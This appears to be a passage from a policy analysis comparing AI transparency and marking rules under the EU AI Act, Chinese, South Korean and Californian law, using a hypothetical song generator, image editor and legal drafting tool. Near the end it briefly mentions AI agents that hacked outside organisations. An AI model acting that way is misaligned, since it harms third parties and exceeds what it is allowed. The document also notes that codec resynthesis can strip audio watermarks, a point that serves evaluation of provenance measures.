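Neural codecs expose a serious weakness in audio watermarks. These networks, which YuE's developers used to turn recordings into tokens, can also turn the tokens back into sound. The result resembles the original but is a new reconstruction, and the watermark may be gone. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) attributes this to conflicting aims, since watermarks hide information that people cannot hear and codecs discard such information to save space. It lists four established methods, including AudioSeal and WavMark, whose watermarks withstand most conventional distortions but cannot be reliably recovered after the audio passes through a codec.

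*MusicMark* (2026) measures the difference for music by comparing its own method with AudioSeal-M, which adds a watermark to a finished track. Both performed well on unaltered music, but under attack AudioSeal-M's absolute accuracy was 0.400 and MusicMark's was 0.869. This measure appears to require the detector to recover the whole hidden message, such as a code that identifies the provider. Article 50(2) requires only that the output be detectable as artificial, so a damaged message may still be enough. On that easier test, MusicMark made no errors on music processed by any of the neural codecs.

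The comparison comes from MusicMark's own developers, so an independent one might show a smaller gap. The method also works only while a song is being generated, so a start-up that receives finished songs through an API would depend on the model's developer to add the mark.

Other results are encouraging but incomplete. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, Juvela (2026) included neural codecs among the distortions used to train a speech watermark. Training with two of them, Mimi and SNAC, gave promising protection against codecs not used in training. *NeuMark* (2026) describes another method, whose watermarks survive codecs better than AudioSeal's, but all the methods in its comparison performed poorly when the playback speed changed. WavTokenizer, an extreme codec, also damaged the marks badly.

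The code requires signatories to test common changes, including pitch shifts, time stretching and playing a song through a loudspeaker and recording it again. They must also assess attacks that try to remove a mark or regenerate the content. But the code sets no maximum error rate, and the guidelines do not require methods that are still experimental. A song website could therefore probably comply with a watermark that a determined user can remove by running the song through a codec. The reconstructed file would not contain the metadata either, so for now the marks will mostly identify songs whose makers have not tried to hide their origin.

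### Free detectors, small firms and upstream marks

Signatories to the European Commission's code must offer free detection through a public specification, downloadable software or an online service. They may restrict detectors for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because those detectors are more likely to mislead the public.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work with those of other companies. They could put a public "signpost" in each file that shows which detector to use, or build a shared detector with other signatories. Without such arrangements, someone who suspects a song is AI-generated might have to visit dozens of websites to check it.

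The code lets smaller firms keep simpler compliance records and train staff in proportion to their size, but they still need both layers of marking. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may also charge people who make very large numbers of requests to its detector, if the detector is expensive to run. Regulators, journalists, researchers and civil society groups must always have free access.

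A small developer can save the most by using other companies' marks, detectors and test results. Suppose a start-up builds a website on the Tallinn company's song model. If the model watermarks every song, the start-up can rely on that watermark and on the Tallinn company's tests, provided they meet the code's requirements. It still has to add signed metadata to each download and give listeners access to the detector. It should also test the songs visitors receive, since its own software might damage the watermark by compressing them or changing their speed.

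The start-up remains responsible if the watermark does not work, so its contract with the Tallinn company should cover the watermark, the detector and the test records. Model developers can sign the voluntary code to show that their marking complies, which would make such a contract easier to negotiate. If the model does not add a watermark, the start-up can buy a marking service or use open-source software to mark the finished songs.

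A September 2026 version of the European Commission's list has 95 signatories to the code's section on marking. They include the voice company Resemble.ai and Hastings Music, but not Suno, Udio or the voice company ElevenLabs. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duty and must show that their own measures are adequate. The guidelines suggest that these companies compare their measures with the code, and say that they may receive more requests for information.

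### Which editing tools are exempt

Article 50(2) does not apply to tools to the extent that they assist with standard editing, or do not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. The European Commission gives enough examples to sort most ordinary tools:

| Tool or function | Mark required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar correction | No | The message stays the same |
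| Noise reduction | No | The recording becomes clearer, with the same content |
| Translation | No | The Commission treats it as a minor alteration |
| Transcription | No | The words stay the same in another form |
| Summarising | Yes | The tool writes a new, shorter text |
| Imitating a particular person's voice | Yes | The person did not say the words |
| Inserting an object into a photograph | Yes, if it changes the meaning | The picture shows something that was not there |

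Translation is the most surprising exemption, because a translation engine generates every word it outputs. At least one lawyer read the European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), published on 8 May, as covering translation engines. The July text lists "AI-generated translations of text" among the exempt alterations, beside spellchecking. This is reasonable when a translation keeps the author's meaning, but a bad one can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and the reader would see no mark indicating that a machine translated it.

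A narrow translator trained from scratch can therefore fall outside both the model duties and the marking duty. The same is probably true of an upscaler, since the Commission exempts rescaling and filling in pixels for clarity. A narrow song generator falls outside the model duties, but its provider must still mark the output.

Whether inpainting must be marked depends on the edit. The Commission exempts removing dust spots and extending an image to fit a new shape, but not replacing a face. The exemption applies to each output separately, so a photo-editing tool that sharpens pictures and adds people to them has to mark only the pictures it changes substantially. Marking everything would be simpler, but a checker would then report a lightly sharpened news photograph as AI-manipulated.

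It is less clear whether text-to-speech tools must mark their output. The Commission requires marks for realistic speech in a specific person's voice, and exempts customised voices that help people with disabilities to communicate. It does not directly address an invented voice reading a user's text aloud. The tool keeps the meaning of the words but creates a new audio performance, and the Commission lists the format and type of media among the factors to consider. The provider of such a tool would be wise to mark its output.

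### When the duty began

Generators launched since 2 August 2026 have had to mark their output from the first day, and the extra time for older systems ended on 2 December. Providers do not have to mark songs or pictures generated before 2 August.

The extra four months applied only to marking and detection. Deployers have had to label deepfakes since 2 August, even those they make with older systems.

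### Labels for deepfakes

Article 50(2) requires the provider of a system to add a mark that software can read. Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes separately, in a way that people can see or hear. Article 3(60) defines deepfakes as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Deployers must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

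Suppose a record label uses the Tallinn website to make a song in the style of a well-known singer. The European Commission's examples of deepfakes that are also artistic works include music that resembles an existing artist's individual style. The record label must disclose the use of AI, but in a way that does not spoil the song, such as a visible notice beside it in a streaming app. For audio deepfakes that fall outside this artistic exception, the code requires a short spoken notice at the start.

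The example stretches the Act's definition, which covers existing people and things but does not mention styles. A cloned voice clearly resembles a person, but a new singer performing in a similar style may not. A court could well decide that such a song is not a deepfake unless listeners would think the famous singer had recorded it.

Suppose an online shop generates a picture of a kettle that looks shinier and better made than the one it sells. The Commission treats this as a deepfake because it could mislead buyers about the product. The shop must put a visible label on the picture and cannot rely on the generator's hidden watermark. An accurate photograph of the kettle placed in a generated kitchen would probably not need a deepfake label, as long as the scene did not mislead buyers about the kettle.

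A parent who makes a deepfake for a family Christmas card is not a deployer and so does not have to label it, but the provider of the image generator must still mark the picture.

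## Classifying by output, reach, training data or harm instead of generality

The AI Act's marking duty applies to a song generator whether or not the underlying model is general-purpose. Other laws on generative AI classify tools by what they produce, how many people use them or what data they were trained on, rather than by how many tasks the model can perform. Parts of the AI Act classify tools by the harm they could do.

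Suppose three companies offer their products to the public in the EU, California, China and South Korea:

- a song generator with 3 million monthly users, whose developers trained the model from scratch on songs;
- an image editor with 20,000 monthly users and a small model that can only replace parts of photographs;
- a legal drafting tool, whose maker fine-tuned another company's general language model on 100 million tokens of contracts.

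None of these companies is the provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act.

### By output: China and South Korea

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They don't cover a generator that a company builds only for its own staff. Providers of even narrow models must take training data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of their algorithms with the regulator.

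China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put a label in the metadata of generated files. If the content could mislead the public, they must also add a label that people can see or hear. For audio, a national standard allows a spoken notice or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. Users can ask for a file without the audible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated.

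South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and to label its output. Labels on sound, images or video that could pass for real must be easy to recognise, though artistic works can carry them in a way that does not spoil the work. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

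Under the Korean Act, output triggers only these transparency duties. Safety duties begin at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending have their own rules. Foreign companies need a local representative only if they are large enough, for example if they have a million daily users in South Korea. A legislature can therefore choose a different trigger for each duty.

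### By reach: California's short-lived threshold

California's AI Transparency Act originally regulated generators by reach. When it took effect on 2 August 2026, it applied to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users (TechInformed, *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*). On 30 September the governor signed SB 1000, which removed this threshold with immediate effect. The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California, according to the enacted text published by CalMatters (2026). The image editor, which previously had no duties under the Act, now has the same duties as the song generator.

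Both companies must now embed a hidden disclosure in their output, as far as technically feasible. It must include the provider, the system and its version, the time, and whether the system created or altered the content. They must also give users a free tool for checking these disclosures, but SB 1000 lets them rely on another company's, which should help small firms. Cropping, resizing, sharpening and removing noise need no disclosure. The disclosure duty does not cover text, so it does not apply to the legal drafting tool's output.

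Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that a company licensing its generator to others must tell them about California's law. If the company learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. The company does not have to monitor its licensees.

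California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, which is hard on small firms. In the EU, small companies face the lower of the two limits on fines, so if the image editor has a turnover of €200,000, its maximum fine for failing to mark output is €6,000. In California it could owe more than that after two days.

The Act still uses reach to decide which distributors it covers. Social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users will have duties from 1 January 2027. A user threshold makes more sense for distributors than for generators, because the number of people who use an image editor is a poor predictor of how many will see its pictures. One person using an editor with 20,000 users could make a fake photograph that reaches millions through a social network.

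### By training data: AB 2013 and proposals for more disclosure

Since 1 January 2026, another Californian law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It covers free and paid systems released since 2022. It has no threshold for company size and no general exemption for open-weight models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain protected works, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them.

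All three example companies must publish a summary. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3110* defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for public use, and fine-tuning can count if it materially changes how the system works or performs. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, the duty covers data "used by the developer", so the maker of the legal drafting tool can probably describe its contracts and leave the rest to the original developer. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a start-up could fine-tune a large general model on 500 million songs without publishing anything about them.

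The AI Act does not require the Tallinn company to publish a summary of its training data, but California's AB 2013 does if the company offers its website to Californians. European songwriters may benefit from this difference, because anyone in Europe can read the published summary.

They would probably not learn much. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, data from partnerships, and information from users and human trainers. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, uses similarly broad groups. A songwriter could not find out from such a disclosure whether a company had copied her album.

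xAI is also challenging the law in court. It argues that California is compelling it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that the summaries could reveal trade secrets. District Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information ends. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting disclosure, argues that the public needs to know more about systems that are becoming part of online life. Lawfare expects the case to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws.

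AB 412, a Californian bill from the 2025–2026 session, would require developers to give rights owners a way to ask online about the use of their own works, according to the amended text in LegiScan's *CA AB412*. It would apply to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative model for commercial use in California, regardless of how general the model is. Being able to ask would suit the songwriter better than a summary, but answering thousands of requests could cost a small developer far more than writing one document.

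European proposals are less specific about narrow models. In a non-binding resolution of March 2026 on copyright and generative AI, the European Parliament called for an itemised list of the protected works that AI companies use. If such a rule became law for all generative AI, the Tallinn company would have to disclose far more than the Lisbon company does now. The Digital Omnibus, adopted in July 2026, left Article 53 unchanged.

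The European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), an opinion by copyright scholars, asks the EU to clarify which companies the obligations in copyright law and the AI Act cover. That question matters to makers of narrow tools, but the opinion describes generative AI models as "a type of GPAI model". This description overlooks narrow generators and therefore the main gap in the disclosure rules.

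### By harm: the ban on intimate imagery

The AI Act's newest prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban applies to any AI system, whatever the size or breadth of its model.

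A provider breaks the rule if it supplies a system intended for making such material. It also does so if it supplies a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and that users can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make the material without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

The ban matters most to the image editor. An editor that can fill in any part of a photograph could replace someone's clothes with realistic nudity, even if its maker advertises it for removing litter from holiday pictures. The maker might block such requests, check pictures before showing them and let people report misuse. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the risk.

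The ban on non-consensual imagery does not cover a tool that only adjusts the brightness or background of an existing intimate picture, because the tool does not make the picture reveal more. The ban does cover audio, and the recital mentions realistic depictions of a person's voice, so a song generator that can imitate real singers may need safeguards too.

Testing these safeguards can be difficult because a company that tries to make its system produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime. Recital 13 allows legitimate testing where national law provides a defence, so a small firm may need legal advice before testing its own product.

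Small companies also face the lower of the two limits for prohibited practices, so the maker of a "nudification" app with a turnover of €200,000 could be fined at most €14,000 (7% of its turnover). Authorities can also take a product off the market, and the ban does not prevent criminal prosecution, which may deter the makers of such apps more than the fine.

### By use: the high-risk list

The AI Act's high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and assessing students. It does not include making songs or editing photographs, but it could include the legal drafting tool, depending on the customer. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* explains that the list includes systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The tool is not high-risk if a law firm uses it to draft leases, but it probably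 is if its maker sells it to judges for drafting the reasons for their decisions.

The provider of a court version would then need risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy testing, among other things. These rules apply from 2 December 2027. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as one that only performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that only put a judge's citations into a standard format might qualify, but its provider would have to document the assessment and register the system.

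This approach treats restrictions on use differently from the definition of a general-purpose model. A general model stays general even when its provider blocks every request except those for songs, but a provider can keep its system from being classed as high-risk by genuinely excluding the listed high-risk uses. Large model providers object that paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would make almost every general system high-risk, because such a system can do almost anything. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, a member of the Act's Advisory Forum, replies that the paragraph applies only when a provider presents a system as able to do anything and does not genuinely limit the high-risk uses. A line in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider still advertised those uses.

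A regulator can also restrict how people use a tool instead of classifying the tool. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces a law that bars lawyers from handing core work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI. The law binds the lawyer who uses the drafting tool, not the company that makes it.

### Three tools under every scheme

| Scheme | Song generator | Image editor | Legal drafting tool |
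|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose models | No duties | No duties | Duties for the original model's provider only |
| AI Act: marking | Mark songs | Mark substantial edits | Mark drafted text |
| China | Label songs; possibly file the algorithm | Label pictures | Label text |
| South Korea | Notify users and label songs | Notify users and label pictures | Notify users and label text |
| California's AI Transparency Act, before SB 1000 | Disclosure and checking tool | No duties | No duties |
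| California's AI Transparency Act, now | Disclosure and checking tool | Disclosure and checking tool, except for minor edits | No marking duty |
| California's AB 2013 | Publish a data summary | Publish a data summary | Publish a summary of its fine-tuning data |
| AI Act: high-risk list | Not listed | Not listed | Listed if intended for courts |
| AI Act: intimate imagery ban | Safeguards if it can imitate real voices | Safeguards needed | Unlikely to apply |

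The song generator has the widest audience and may have been trained on millions of protected recordings, but it has no duties under the first scheme. The image editor has the fewest users and the most serious potential for abuse, which a regulator would not notice from its size or the breadth of its model.

### How the bases compare

| Basis | Does it reach the intended harm? | Can a small firm check it cheaply? | Can redesign avoid it? | Is it stable as models improve? |
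|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Yes for unforeseen uses, poorly for copyright | Only in clear cases | Yes, by training narrower models | No |
| Output | Yes for deception | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Reach | Partly | Yes | Sometimes, by dividing a service | Yes, but user numbers change |
| Training data | Yes for copyright | Yes, for data it used itself | Partly, by using synthetic data | Mostly |
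| Harm or use | Yes, if the list includes it | Often for uses, less so for the imagery ban | Yes, by preventing the harm | Only with regular updates |

Output is the easiest basis to check because a company knows whether its product makes songs. It is also hard to evade, since a company whose song generator stopped producing audio would have little to sell. The company could export musical notes for another program to play, but few listeners want those. The weakness of this basis is that it treats all songs alike, and labelling a song as AI-generated does not help the musicians whose recordings were used to train the model.

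A training-data test has a loophole when developers train on another model's output. The developers of Muse, who trained on songs made by Suno, could accurately describe their data as synthetic without knowing which recordings Suno had used. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose that they used synthetic data, but a songwriter trying to find out whether their recordings were used would still have to look for Suno's summary. Requiring developers to name the generator that made the data could partly close this loophole.

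Redesigning a product to avoid a rule can serve the rule's purpose. When the image editor's provider adds safeguards that stop the tool from undressing people, it avoids the ban in the way legislators intended. But if a company trains separate models for songs, speech and sound effects only to escape Chapter V, it may use the same recordings as before and only reduce its paperwork.

Generality is the least stable of the five criteria because a song model may acquire other abilities as developers improve it, and its provider has to test for them. Harm-based lists are often late because legislators tend to add a harm only after it has become common. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 without the imagery ban and added it after nudification apps had spread. The Commission can update the high-risk list itself, but a new prohibition needs an amendment to the Act.

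### Which duties should still depend on generality

The best argument for keeping generality as a trigger is that companies using another provider's general model cannot easily foresee where it will fail, so they need information from that provider. A company that licenses a song model needs less information, though it may still need details of the watermark. California's licensing rule suggests that regulators could address this need separately, by requiring the provider of any generator to give licensees what they need for marking, without requiring full documentation of the model.

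Generality is also a reasonable trigger for the systemic risk duties. A regulator cannot list every harmful use of a model that can write code, plan and persuade, and some harms may not come from any intended use. For example, classifying the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked outside organisations by their models' declared purpose would have missed the danger. abeldantas argues for applying the systemic risk rules and the high-risk rules in parallel, the first to what a model can do and the second to how people use a system. This seems right, because a chatbot with strong hacking skills and a weak recruitment tool need different checks.

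Classifying by generality can miss dangerous narrow models. A model trained only on genetic sequences, for example, might help someone design a virus but would escape the systemic risk duties. This is a reason to add targeted rules while keeping generality as the criterion. California has just taken a similar approach by requiring gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check the genetic material they send out.

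A model's breadth is a poor basis for deciding who must provide a training summary, as the Lisbon and Tallinn companies illustrate. A legislature can require a summary from narrow and general developers alike, as AB 2013 does. A company that trained its own model should already know where its data came from, so the extra work is mostly writing it down. Extending the separate copyright policy duty to narrow developers would achieve less, because they must respect reservations of rights anyway.

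A rule as broad as California's would also cover a student who puts a small poem generator online. The EU could avoid this by exempting developers who use only a small number of protected works, or only works they own. It could protect trade secrets by asking for sources and collection dates rather than full lists of files.

The Commission cannot use guidelines to extend the training-data summary requirement to narrow models, because Article 53 applies only to general-purpose models. Legislators could amend that article or put the duty in copyright law. The European Copyright Society points out that the copyright directive protects private rights, while the AI Act regulates products. A disclosure duty in the directive could therefore depend on whether protected works were used, and legislators could let songwriters enforce it in court without waiting for the AI Office to act.
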